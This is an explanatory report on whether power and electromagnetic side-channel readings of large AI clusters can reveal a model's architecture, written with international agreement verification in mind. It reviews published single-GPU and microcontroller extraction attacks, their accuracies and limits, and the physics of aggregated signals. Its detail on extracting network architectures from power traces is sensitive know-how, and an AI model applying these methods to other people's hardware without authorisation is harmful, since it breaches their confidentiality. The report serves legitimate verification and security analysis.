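# Whether power and electromagnetic measurements of a large AI cluster can reveal the architecture of the model it runs

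## Side channels, training clusters and the places where power is measured

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw or electromagnetic emission, that reveals something about the computation. Researchers have used side channels on single chips to recover a neural network's architecture (the number, kinds and sizes of its layers). Large AI models, however, train on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic, such as GPUs and TPUs. A sensor at a rack or at the building's power supply picks up many of them at once, and it is unclear whether anyone could work out an architecture from that combined signal. One view is that adding up so many devices erases the detail, while another is that training keeps the devices in step, so any pattern they share gets stronger as the cluster grows.

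Whether power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal a model's architecture has become a practical question because of proposals for checking international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which uses analog sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, to check that a data center runs only the work its operator has declared. Inspectors could fit these sensors to existing buildings and would not have to trust the operator's own hardware. The host, however, would have to trust the sensors, which Baker and colleagues warn could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich judge today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against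 attackers who measure its emissions. Even a meter without hidden functions might record enough to reveal a model's design, which would give the host a good reason to keep it out. The host's objection would be much weaker if the measurements could not reveal the design.

### What a cluster does during training

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines it with a large table of learned values, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. An observer could learn the architecture without learning the weights. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million weights. Someone who learned the number of layers and the width would know much of the architecture but none of the weights.

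Training repeats a cycle called an iteration. In the forward pass, data go through the layers from first to last to produce a prediction. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. The accelerators then exchange gradients and update the weights. The data for one iteration often do not fit in memory at once, so the training program splits them into micro-batches, runs a forward and a backward pass on each, and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. An iteration with eight micro-batches therefore has eight forward passes, eight backward passes and one update.

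How the accelerators divide this work strongly affects what a shared meter measures. One example is eight accelerators running a network like Kimpson's, eight layers deep and 1,024 wide.

With data parallelism, each of the eight accelerators holds a full copy of the network and processes an eighth of the data. All eight run layer 1 at about the same time, then layer 2, and so on. They communicate mainly toward the end of the iteration, when they average their gradients.

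Tensor parallelism splits each layer into eight slices, giving each accelerator, say, 128 columns of the weight matrix. No accelerator can finish a layer alone, so they exchange partial results in many short bursts within every layer, during both the forward and backward passes.

Under pipeline parallelism, the first accelerator holds layer 1, the second holds layer 2, and so on, and each micro-batch passes through them in order. At a given moment, the eight accelerators may be running eight different layers. Some are also idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With eight micro-batches and the simplest schedule, a pass takes 15 time slots, and each accelerator works in 8 of them.

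Large training runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. Eight accelerators could hold two copies of the network, with each copy split into two stages of four layers and each stage spread over two accelerators. A meter on all eight would pick up four devices working somewhere in layers 1 to 4 and four somewhere in layers 5 to 8. Under pure data parallelism, the same meter would pick up all eight devices working on the same layer.

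### Why power draw follows the work

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard law for the power of a digital chip:

P = α C V² f + P_static

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the total capacitance of the logic, a measure of how much charge the circuits take to switch. The activity factor α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. The last term accounts for current that leaks through the chip whether or not it is computing.

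In this law, software affects power mostly through α. A large matrix multiplication keeps the arithmetic units switching on nearly every cycle. When the chip waits for gradients from its neighbors, most of those units stop switching, so α and the power both drop. Layers that spend their time fetching data from memory draw an amount of power somewhere in between. A fast enough trace (a series of measurements of one quantity over time) of one chip's power therefore rises and falls as the computation moves from one kind of operation to the next.

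Over a whole training iteration, power draw differs mainly between arithmetic and communication. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a training facility using figures that the power engineers Ko and Zhu drew from published measurements: about one cycle per second, arithmetic for 55–80% of each iteration, and a fall of about 30% in power while the accelerators synchronize. A single accelerator hardly shows this pattern because it has no others to wait for. The paper reports that on one fully loaded A100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, a draw of about 370 W varied by only a few watts with each iteration.

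Inferring computation from power is harder than the reverse, because many workloads can produce the same power reading. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the voltage, and how far the data are from the arithmetic units. Estimates for one older chip process range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules for arithmetic and on-chip memory access. Kimpson and colleagues bounded this ambiguity in their paper on covert compute. On A100s, in the worst case, a power trace could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. This severely limits how well operations can be counted, but the bound uses only total energy over a period. It leaves out the order and duration of the rises and falls in power, which would be most useful to an observer trying to infer the architecture.

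### From the chip to the grid connection

Each step away from the chip adds more equipment to the sum.

At the chip, voltage regulators convert the board's supply to the low voltage that the logic uses. A probe between the regulator and the chip, or a magnetic sensor just above the chip, measures a single chip. Either is awkward to install in a working data center. Baker and colleagues note that precise readings for individual chips may require changing the server's design to add a part between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

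A board cable is easier to reach. Kimpson clamped a current probe around the auxiliary supply cable of an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU. A measurement there combines the power used by the chip and its memory with the losses in the regulators. The probe had no voltage channel and passed only changes faster than 34 Hz, so it recorded fluctuations in current but not the steady draw.

A rack meter measures the total power drawn by dozens of accelerators, along with ordinary processors, network switches and fans. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. They note that isolating the accelerators' share requires estimating the power used by everything else and subtracting it, which introduces error.

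A reading at the main switchboard combines the power draw of many racks and all the jobs running on them. Between the racks and the switchboard is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load through short outages. Like other equipment on the power path, it can also smooth fluctuations in the draw.

The last measurement point is the grid connection, where the reading combines the power use of the whole site, including the cooling and any batteries that are charging. This makes it hard to tell why the load changed. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents that has not yet been peer reviewed, Cheerla (2026) notes that a cut in workload and a switch to backup supply can look identical at this point in a simple model of the load. Some of the computation's rhythm is still detectable, however. The Virginia utility Dominion found an oscillation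 of about 0.40 Hz in a year-long grid record and at first took it for a stability problem, but the cause was the computing load cycling up and down.

The grid connection is also where an observer depends least on the host's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods and group it with those a state can use on its own, for instance by obtaining grid data through espionage. They would convert a site's energy use into a rough count of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI work. They concede that such coarse figures may catch only large violations.

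A treaty would have to specify where along this chain to measure power. Baker and colleagues estimate that one sensor for every data-center chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. A few standard electricity meters, by contrast, can cover a building. Kimpson and colleagues expect real agreements to put meters at the rack or the facility input, with about ten readings a second. Results from a board cable do not necessarily apply to such a meter. Cheerla makes the same point about data-center evidence in general, arguing that a recording at one boundary does not establish what happens at another.

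### Sampling rate, the Nyquist limit and noise

A meter takes readings at intervals, and it needs more than two readings per cycle to register both the rise and the fall. It can therefore resolve only frequencies below half its sampling rate, a threshold called the Nyquist limit.

The instruments' sampling rates differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Kimpson's probe took just under 200,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose earlier experiment he builds on, sampled GPU supply current about 10 million times a second. Utilities monitor the grid with phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 or 60 times a second.

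| Instrument | Measurement point | Readings per second | Nyquist limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe | board cable | about 10 million | about 5 MHz |
| Kimpson's current probe | board cable | about 200,000 | about 100 kHz |
| Phasor measurement unit | grid connection | 30 or 60 | 15 or 30 Hz |
| Treaty meter that Kimpson and colleagues expect | rack or facility input | about 10 | about 5 Hz |
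| On-chip telemetry counter | chip | 1 | 0.5 Hz |

The telemetry counter in the bottom row is the slowest of the five instruments, even though it is closest to the computation.

Fluctuations above the limit appear in the trace at a false, lower frequency unless a filter removes them first, an effect known as aliasing. A cadence of 0.9 Hz, read once a second, looks like a slow wave of 0.1 Hz. Aliasing can help an observer who only wants to know whether some rhythm is present. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, a meter with two readings a second still detected training reliably, although half the possible cadences lay above its 1 Hz limit, because those cadences appeared at lower frequencies. Aliasing is much less useful for measuring a layer, because many true frequencies produce the same false one and an observer can't tell them apart from the trace alone.

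A pattern below the limit must also be distinguishable from noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the pattern's strength with that of everything else in the same frequency range. This includes instrument error, but at a large site other workloads may matter more. In the simulated facility, workload fluctuations exceeded the meter's own noise by a factor of roughly a thousand to ten thousand in the band searched, so a more precise meter would have helped little there. An observer can still reduce unrelated fluctuations by a factor of about √K by aligning and averaging K iterations. Alignment is difficult because slow components, hot chips and crowded network links keep changing how long an iteration takes.

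### How the swings of many devices add up

The disagreement about clusters comes down, to begin with, to a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each of N devices has a power draw that swings around its average with the same amplitude A and frequency f:

p_i(t) = A cos(2πft + φ_i)

The phase φ_i says where in the cycle device i happens to be. A meter sees the sum. Square that sum and average it over many cycles, and the result is

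(A²/2) × [N + the sum of cos(φ_i − φ_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j]

The N in the bracket comes from multiplying each device's swing by itself, and the N(N − 1) cosines come from multiplying each device's swing by every other device's.

If all the devices swing together, every phase difference is zero and every cosine equals 1, so the bracket becomes N + N(N − 1) = N². Its square root is N, so the total swing is N times that of one device, a result called coherent addition.

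If the timings are unrelated, the cosines are positive about as often as negative and average to zero. Only N remains in the bracket, so the typical swing of the total grows as √N. This is called incoherent addition. A particular set of phases can give a somewhat larger or smaller swing.

If 10,000 devices each swing by 100 W, their combined swing is 1 MW when they move in step and about 100 W × √10,000, or 10 kW, when they vary independently. If each device draws 700 W on average, the cluster draws 7 MW, so the swing is about 14% of the total in the first case and 0.14% in the second.

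The devices in this derivation can also be copies of a model. Kimpson and colleagues apply the second law to independent copies that answer users' requests, whose combined fluctuations should grow only as the square root of the number of copies. They also found that an A100's power-management loop adds a spectral line to the power trace at 0.31–0.45 Hz. They expect the loops of many cards to add incoherently while synchronized training adds coherently, so training should stand out better in a large cluster than in a small one. They had no measured multi-GPU site on which to test this prediction, and their facility traces are modeled.

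Whether devices count as "in step" also depends on the pattern being measured. Suppose the timing spread, the standard deviation across devices of the time at which each reaches the same point in the computation, is 0.1 milliseconds. This is negligible compared with a one-second iteration, so the devices' signals add coherently at the iteration frequency. But it is a quarter of the cycle for a layer that lasts 0.4 milliseconds, so the peaks of some devices begin to fill the troughs of others. The same cluster can therefore follow both laws at once, at different frequencies.

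### Five levels of detail

A claim that a signal survives aggregation means little unless it specifies which signal, because the possible signals differ widely in duration. Suppose an iteration takes one second, including 0.7 seconds of arithmetic on eight micro-batches, and every accelerator works on all 80 layers of the network. Each micro-batch then takes about 88 milliseconds. Since the backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass, the forward pass takes about 29 milliseconds, or a little under 0.4 milliseconds per layer.

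| Level of detail | What an observer must get right | Rate of the pattern in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training is under way | training, as opposed to answering requests, other computing or idling | about 1 Hz |
| 2. Iteration timing | iterations per second, and how that changes | 1 Hz |
| 3. Schedule within an iteration | number of micro-batches, length of the arithmetic and communication phases | about 11 Hz |
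| 4. Number and kinds of layers | 80 layers, and which type each one is | about 1.4 kHz (backward) to 2.7 kHz (forward) |
| 5. Layer dimensions | width of each layer and sizes of its parts | tens of kHz and above |

The rates are illustrative and would change with a different model or division of the work, but the gap between the third and fourth levels is large enough to remain after most such changes. A meter that takes ten readings a second is fast enough to track iterations but not micro-batches. A phasor measurement unit at 60 frames a second is fast enough for micro-batches but about a hundred times too slow for layers.

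The test is the same at each level. An observer who has only the trace must state the answer, with a known error rate, for models that were not used to develop the method. The answer must also improve on a guess from public knowledge. A method that reports only that a large language model is a transformer with tens of layers fails this test, because anyone could guess that without a power trace.

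An observer who succeeds at one level in the table may still fail at the levels above it. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detectors on five simulated loads that were not training, including a non-AI program with a training-shaped cycle and a generator of periodic user requests. Every detector labeled all five as training in at least 97% of traces. An observer can therefore measure a cycle's period correctly and still misidentify its cause. The first level is even harder when the operator wants to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would likely be difficult to classify chip activity from power and similar outside measurements against a well-resourced state. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples.

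## What measurements on a single device have revealed

Researchers with a sensor on one chip have identified the order of a network's layers and most of their dimensions, the two finest levels of detail. They relied on conditions that would mostly be absent when measuring a whole rack or facility. Some of the high accuracies reported in this literature are also for an easier task than working out an unknown design.

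In recognition, the observer compares a new trace with example traces from a list of known models and picks the model that matches best. Recovery is harder because the observer hasn't seen the network before and has to build up a description of it layer by layer. Researchers often call both tasks "extraction".

Recovering a model's architecture requires far more information from the trace than recognizing the model from a list. Choosing among 15 listed models requires log₂ 15, or about 4, bits. Assigning each of 50 operations to one of 12 types requires up to 50 × log₂ 12, or about 180, bits, before any dimensions are determined. Conventions of network design make many of those sequences unlikely, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 4 bits. A recognition method also cannot give the right answer when the model is not on its list. It can succeed without detecting any layers if,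 for example, the listed models take different amounts of time to run.

### Microcontrollers

The earliest experiment here used chips far simpler than an accelerator. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues ran small networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel chip and a 32-bit ARM chip clocked at 84 MHz. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron takes inputs from all the neurons in the previous layer. The researchers opened the package of the 8-bit chip, held an electromagnetic probe close to it and used signals from the chip to mark the start and end of each run. They assumed the observer did not know the architecture but could feed the network known inputs.

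A microcontroller carries out one multiplication at a time. To compute a neuron's output, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear formula. Multiplications and activation functions leave different patterns in the trace, so Batina and colleagues could count neurons by eye, including all 16 in a network with inner layers of 6, 5 and 5. They identified the activation function from its duration. Across 2,000 measurements of each function, ReLU averaged about 6 microseconds, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages but different minimum times, 52 and 152 microseconds.

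Layer boundaries were harder to find, because every layer repeats the same pattern. Batina and colleagues located them by testing guesses about the weights. They multiplied each guessed weight by a known input and counted the 1s in the product's binary form, since the chip draws more power when it moves more 1s. They then checked whether this count correlated with the measured emissions across runs. A neuron in the first inner layer receives the network's inputs, while a neuron in the next layer receives the outputs of neurons already worked out. To place a neuron, the researchers tried both assumptions and kept the one with the stronger correlation. They tested single weights on the 8-bit chip with 1,000 traces each, and the ARM chip required about twice as many measurements.

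This approach reveals the weights as well as the architecture, but it depends on the chip handling one number at a time. GPUs perform thousands of multiplications at once, so experiments on them have mostly looked for patterns produced by a whole layer or a whole model.

### A magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable. The magnetic field around a cable is proportional to the current in it, so the sensor in effect measured the GPU's current draw, 47,000 times a second. The observer sent the network a single batch of inputs of known size and had another GPU of the same model to practice on. The observer did not know the architecture, run any code on the target machine or need the network's output.

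Layers show up in this signal because software runs a network on a GPU as a series of kernels, small programs that the chip's many cores carry out together. Each kernel performs one step, such as an activation function, and has to finish before the next one starts. The cores briefly go idle in between, and the current drops sharply. Because the cores of a single chip work and pause together, their changes in current add coherently, and the trace contains a block for each step with a dip on either side.

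Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind and size of the operation, not on the particular numbers in the calculation, so an observer can use it to learn about the architecture but not the weights. The batch had to be large enough to keep the cores busy, typically 64 to 96 images for networks built for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Once every core is in use, a larger batch lengthens the blocks without making them stronger.

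Maia and colleagues first built a set of examples by running 500 networks, with 70,933 steps in total, on their own GPU while profiling software recorded when each step began and ended. The sensor and the profiler used different clocks, so the researchers aligned them by running a short burst of heavy computation before each network, which left a spike in the trace.

A recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, segments a new trace and labels its steps in one operation. It takes in 128 readings at a time (about 2.7 milliseconds) and assigns each reading to one of 12 kinds of step. To label a reading, it also uses the readings before and after it, which helps because some steps usually follow others. For example, pooling, which shrinks an image by merging neighboring values, tends to come after convolutions. A new segment begins wherever the label changes. A cleanup program then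 merges neighboring segments that have the same label and removes implausible results, such as an activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it.

The next task is to infer dimensions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Its dimensions include the width of the filter, the stride (how far the filter moves each time), the padding (a border added around the image) and the size of the image before and after. Maia and colleagues divided each segment into N equal windows and recorded the average signal in each window, along with the segment's duration. They did the same for the next segment, because an activation or pooling step does more work when the convolution passes it a larger image. A separate neural network estimated each dimension from these 2N + 2 numbers.

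Separate estimates often contradict one another. The output of one layer has to fit the next, and within a convolution the sizes have to satisfy

s_out = ⌊(s_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1)/a + 1⌋

where s_in and s_out are the image widths, p is the padding, k the filter width, a the stride and d the dilation, or spacing between the filter's weights. The brackets mean rounding down. The last step finds the whole numbers x_i that obey all such rules at once and lie closest to the initial estimates x_i*, by minimizing the sum of (x_i − x_i*)².

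Suppose the input image is 32 pixels wide, and the estimates are an output width of 31.3, a filter width of 3, and a padding, stride and dilation of 1 each. With those settings, the formula gives an output width of 32. Changing 31.3 to 32 gives a squared error of 0.7², or 0.49. Changing the padding to 0 would give an output width of 30 and a total squared error of 1.3² + 1², or 2.69, so 32 is the better answer. Knowing the input size fixes the first number in the chain, which narrows down all the later ones.

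#### Accuracy and limits

On a Titan V, an older Nvidia graphics card, the classifier labeled 96.8% of readings correctly. This figure makes the classifier look better than it was, because three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which it rarely missed. It did much worse on short steps. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for convolutions but 0.59 for the sigmoid function and 0.50 for average pooling.

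For whole networks, the sequence of steps was exactly right in 40 of 64 test cases. Across all 64, the corrections needed (steps to add, remove or relabel) averaged 11.8% of the steps in the network. Since 40 networks needed no corrections, the average for the other 24 must have been nearly a third.

Estimates of the dimensions were more accurate. On 1,804 convolutional layers, Maia and colleagues estimated filter width, stride, padding and image sizes with 96–97% accuracy. They gave no accuracy figure for the number of filters in each layer, which sets the layer's width, so they only partly reached the fifth level of detail.

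The reconstructed networks were also trained from scratch and compared with the originals on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The original ResNet-101 scored 91.6%, and the version reconstructed from Titan V measurements scored 91.9%. Similar scores are weak evidence of a similar architecture, though. The reconstructed AlexNet, a much shallower network, scored 85.3% against the original's 81.7%, a wider gap than one would expect from two copies of the same design.

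The method depends on training on similar hardware. When trained on one GTX 1080 and tested on another in a different computer, the classifier labeled 94.5% of readings correctly. Maia and colleagues then trained it on five cards and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was 93.9% when the sixth was a GTX 1080, which had similar cards in the training set, but 61.3% when it was the older GTX 960. They kept the software versions the same throughout, because an update can alter the signal. They also note that optimization software can merge common pairs of steps into one, which creates new kinds of step for the classifier to learn.

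These results all concern inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries. Maia and colleagues suggested that someone observing a training run could pick out the forward passes and combine the results from many of them, which might even improve accuracy, but they did not try it. Their method also assumes that the layers form a single sequence. The trace shows the order in which steps ran but not where each step's output went, so it is not enough to determine the layout of a network with many branches.

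### Slower readings of slower layers

A treaty meter with ten readings a second would be thousands of times slower than Maia's sensor, so it matters how much of this detail requires a fast sensor. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took only 1,000 readings a second and reported higher accuracy.

Gao and colleagues targeted an ordinary Intel processor and used no external sensor. Intel processors keep a running count of their own energy use. Software in one container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, could read this count while a neural network ran in another. Gao and colleagues trained their classifiers on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested them on 5,760 traces from 1,152 architectures that were not in the training set. One trace was enough to analyze a network. The error in the sequence of layers was 0.25%, compared with 11.8% for Maia and colleagues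 by the same measure. The average F1 score for the dimensions was 0.996.

The number of readings per layer is what matters, and the low rate was enough because the layers were slow. The segments in their data averaged 1,024 readings, or about one second. In the earlier example of a large training run, one layer's forward pass takes a little under 0.4 milliseconds, so a counter taking 1,000 readings a second would usually miss it altogether. Maia's sensor would take about 17 readings of it, and getting 1,024 would require nearly 3 million readings a second.

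Even on the Intel processor, some layers filled only one or two readings and had no visible boundary. Standard training adds up a classifier's errors reading by reading, so ignoring short layers barely raises the total. Gao and colleagues added a penalty that gives every layer equal weight. For each layer, they averaged the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. They then multiplied these averages across the network and took the negative logarithm of the product. If a convolution fills 1,000 readings and another layer fills 2, the short layer supplies 0.2% of the terms in the standard penalty but one of the two factors in the product. When Gao and colleagues trained Maia's classifier on 500 of their networks, it recovered the sequence of layers with 54% accuracy. Their own classifier, which used the new penalty and also looked for shapes in the trace, reached 96% with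 the same number of training networks.

They also recovered the number of filters. The number of operations in a convolution is

C_in × k² × C_out × H × W × B

where C_in is the number of channels coming in, k the filter width, C_out the number of filters, H and W the height and width of the output, and B the batch size. Gao and colleagues noticed that a layer's part of the trace is roughly proportional to this number. They estimated the number of operations from the trace and solved for C_out, since they already had the other quantities.

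Suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 3-by-3 filters, a 56-by-56 output and a batch of 128 images. Each filter then requires about 231 million operations. If an estimate from the trace puts the layer's total at 27 billion operations, the layer has about 117 filters. Gao and colleagues round such results to the nearest power of two, in this case 128.

The rounding hides large errors because any estimate between 91 and 181 becomes 128. It works only if the designer chose a power of two. The language model T5-base has a width of 768, which would be rounded to 1,024.

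Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new networks, which they had generated by the same rules as the training networks. Both sets contained variants of well-known image networks and random combinations of the same few kinds of layer. The classifiers therefore recovered architectures that were not on any list, but these were new arrangements of kinds of layer already seen in training. The researchers obtained almost the same accuracy, 99.04%, from a record of the processor's clock frequency, so the method does not require energy readings.

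### Recognizing known models

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, 2024) had the fastest equipment and attempted the easier task. They held an electromagnetic probe above the chip of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks outside data centers, and took a billion readings a second. A signal from the board started the recording just before each run. The observer already knew that the network was one of 15 published designs for image recognition.

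Horváth and colleagues trained and tuned a classifier on 15,000 traces and tested it on 900. The test networks had the same 15 architectures as the training networks but different random weights. The classifier identified the right architecture from a single trace 99% of the time. The researchers were not surprised, because they could tell most of the designs apart by eye. Three versions of a design called DenseNet, for instance, produce very similar patterns but take different amounts of time. The researchers say the attack fails on an architecture outside these 15 unless the observer adds examples of it to the training data.

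They also tried a method closer to recovering the architecture, using a three-layer network. They ran shortened versions of the network, removing one layer or activation function at a time, and compared the traces. The traces diverged where the missing piece had been. This method requires the observer to run parts of the network on their own device, and the researchers expected it to take a long time for deep networks. They suggested that someone could use it to build a library of layer types and sizes, but they did not test such a library on an unknown design.

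In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) moved on to transformers and to the A40, an Nvidia data-center GPU. They read the chip's power and temperature about seven times a second through Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, which required no external sensor or administrator rights. They imagined an observer who rents one part of a GPU while the target model runs on another. The built-in sensors report figures for the whole chip. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should disable this reporting where security matters more than having the figures.

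Chaudhuri and colleagues tested eight public language models and eight public vision models. For each model, they recorded 100 traces of 120 seconds while the GPU ran the model repeatedly, starting each trace from a chip temperature of 28 °C. They trained classifiers on 80% of the traces and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers identified the correct model family in 95% of cases for language models and 91% for vision models. The researchers also reported 100% accuracy for architectural details such as the number of layers and the number of attention heads (the parallel units in a transformer layer that relate words to one another).

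At seven readings a second, the Nyquist limit is 3.5 Hz, far too low to separate the layers of a model on such a chip. The traces differ in overall level because a larger model draws more power and heats the chip faster. The test traces came from the same models as the training traces, so 100% accuracy means that the classifier chose correctly among configurations it was trained on. Since power rose with the number of layers, a trace of a model outside that set might give a rough idea of its size, but many combinations of depth and width could have that size.

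In a preliminary trial on a laptop GPU, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the power draw of a small translation model rose in steps as it produced its output word by word, and that models with more layers had more steps. Each step accompanied a new word, so the number of steps probably also depends on the length of the sentence. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 W with no visible pattern.

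Other researchers have taken much more frequent readings of data-center GPUs at the board's power cable. In the 80-layer example, Kimpson's probe would take roughly 70 readings during the forward pass of one layer, and Gargiulo and Kulp's about 3,600. Those rates are ample if the regulators on the board let such rapid changes through. Kimpson's aim, however, was to verify declared workloads. An inspector doing this already has the operator's description of the job and only needs to decide whether the trace fits it. Success at this would not show that the inspector could work out a design the operator had kept secret.

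### What the results depended on

Batina, Maia, Gao, Horváth, Chaudhuri and their colleagues all measured one device at a time rather than a combined signal from many, and nearly always from very close by or from inside the device. Gao and colleagues mention an attack that used an antenna several meters from a GPU, but it recovered only shallow networks.

Maia and colleagues tested how unrelated work on the same GPU affects their classifier. They trained it on clean traces from a GTX 1080, then ran extra programs alongside the target network. Light background activity had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy dropped once the extra programs used around 35% of the GPU, when their peaks in the trace were about as high as the target's, and it fell below 50% when they used 45–50%. The target network alone used between 10% and 45% of the GPU, so unrelated work on a similar scale was enough to make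 the classifier unreliable.

Maia's team found that other GPUs in the same computer didn't interfere with the reading if the power cables were more than 7 millimeters apart, because the sensor then picked up only one cable. A rack meter can't separate devices this way. Accelerators running unrelated jobs, of which there could be dozens, would interfere as the extra programs did in Maia's test, while accelerators working in step would strengthen the pattern, as the cores within one GPU do.

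Coarse features seem to be less affected by interference. Chaudhuri and colleagues still reported identifying models with over 89% accuracy when other processes were running on the same GPU. But they were choosing among known models using power levels and temperature, so their result gives little reason to expect that individual layers can be found in a noisy trace.

To use any of these methods unchanged on a training run, an observer would first have to separate the forward passes from the backward passes and gradient exchanges. Unlike Maia and colleagues, the observer also couldn't send a query of a chosen size at a chosen moment. But a training run repeats the same computation thousands of times, while Maia and colleagues had a single query to work with.

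The table lists the main conditions behind the five sets of results. "Missing" marks those that a rack or facility meter would lack.

| Condition | Who relied on it | At a rack or facility meter |
|---|---|---|
| One device supplies nearly all of the signal | all five groups | **Missing** |
| Many readings during a typical layer | Batina and colleagues, Maia and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Horváth and colleagues | **Missing** at about ten readings a second |
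| The observer starts the run or knows when it starts | Batina and colleagues, Maia and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Horváth and colleagues | **Missing** unless the host cooperates |
| Known input size, for layer dimensions | Maia and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | **Missing** unless the host declares it |
| Inference only, with no backward passes or gradient exchange | all five groups | **Missing** during training |
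| Labeled example traces from the same or similar hardware | Maia and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Horváth and colleagues, Chaudhuri and colleagues | Available only with access to a comparable cluster |
| The target is on a list of known models | Horváth and colleagues, Chaudhuri and colleagues | Possible for published models, **missing** for a new design |

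## The case that aggregation erases the architecture signal

Most of the conditions behind the single-device results are missing at a rack or facility meter, but someone might find a method that works without them. The stronger claim is that combining the signals of many accelerators destroys the information about architecture, so no method could recover it. Nobody seems to have defended this claim as a whole, but its parts come from work on chip security, household electricity meters and the power grid.

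The most direct statement of this case is in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which says that combining several GPUs suppresses the high-frequency components of their power draw. The paper cites measurements of fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Its own model of a data center keeps the alternation between arithmetic and communication but replaces all faster changes, including any trace of individual layers, with random noise. This simplification is reasonable for studying grid oscillations near 1 Hz, but Ko and Zhu did not measure whether combining GPUs erases the layers' signal.

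### Aligned traces and summed devices

Someone attacking a single chip often records the same operation many times and averages the traces, which reduces the noise and leaves the pattern. The traces must first be aligned, and *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) describes two common ways to do this. A trigger signal can start each recording at the same point in the computation. Without a trigger, the attacker can shift each trace in time until it differs as little as possible from the others.

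Alignment is difficult even with one chip. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack on the weights of a network running on a small GPU. The chip's clock was unstable, so no single shift could line up two traces along their whole length. The researchers tried elastic alignment, which stretches and squeezes a trace to match another at every moment, but it removed some of the signal they were looking for. They used it only to find the useful part of the trace, then aligned just that part of the raw recordings.

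A meter on a cluster adds the devices together before anyone can align them. Suppose every device produces the same pattern s(t), but device i runs late by τ_i. The meter then measures

P(t) = s(t − τ₁) + s(t − τ₂) + … + s(t − τ_N)

An observer with N separate traces could undo each delay. An observer with only the sum can't.

If two accelerators each alternate between 700 W and 500 W, spending 0.2 milliseconds at each level, and one runs 0.2 milliseconds behind the other, their total is always 1,200 W. Averaging a million iterations doesn't recover the alternation, because averaging only removes what changes from one iteration to the next, and this delay stays the same. With thousands of devices the cancellation is rarely so exact, but adding their power together still smears out features much shorter than the range of delays, while much longer ones survive.

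Some attacks tolerate poor alignment. *SCAUL* (2020) reports recovering an encryption key from 8,500 traces even though the researchers shifted each one at random within a range of 20% of a clock cycle. But their software could examine each trace separately, so the result doesn't carry over to cases where only the sum of the traces is available.

Researchers who also have the individual power traces can measure how much of their variation is lost in the sum. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, does this by dividing a near-maximum rate of change in a server's total power by the sum of the same figure for each of its GPUs. If four GPUs each change by up to 100 W per second and the total changes by up to 300 W per second, the ratio is 0.75, so a quarter of the change has canceled. The recordings have ten readings a second, which is enough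 to apply this test to iterations but far too slow for layers.

### Many activities, one total

A meter gives one number at a time, and many combinations of activity produce the same number. Suppose each of 1,000 accelerators draws 700 W when computing and 400 W when waiting. A reading of 550 kW means that 500 are computing, but about 10²⁹⁹ different sets of 500 would produce that reading.

That figure exaggerates the difficulty. An observer trying to work out the architecture doesn't need to know which accelerators are busy, because in a training run they all execute parts of the same program, and that program is what the observer wants to identify. The ambiguity matters only if different architectures would produce the same total.

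Researchers have studied a similar problem in homes, where they try to tell from a single electricity meter which appliances are on. Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, derived an upper limit on the success of any method. In the simplest case, an observer has to choose between two equally likely scenarios, and each reading contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible chance of choosing correctly is

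P = Φ(d/2), with d = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖ / σ

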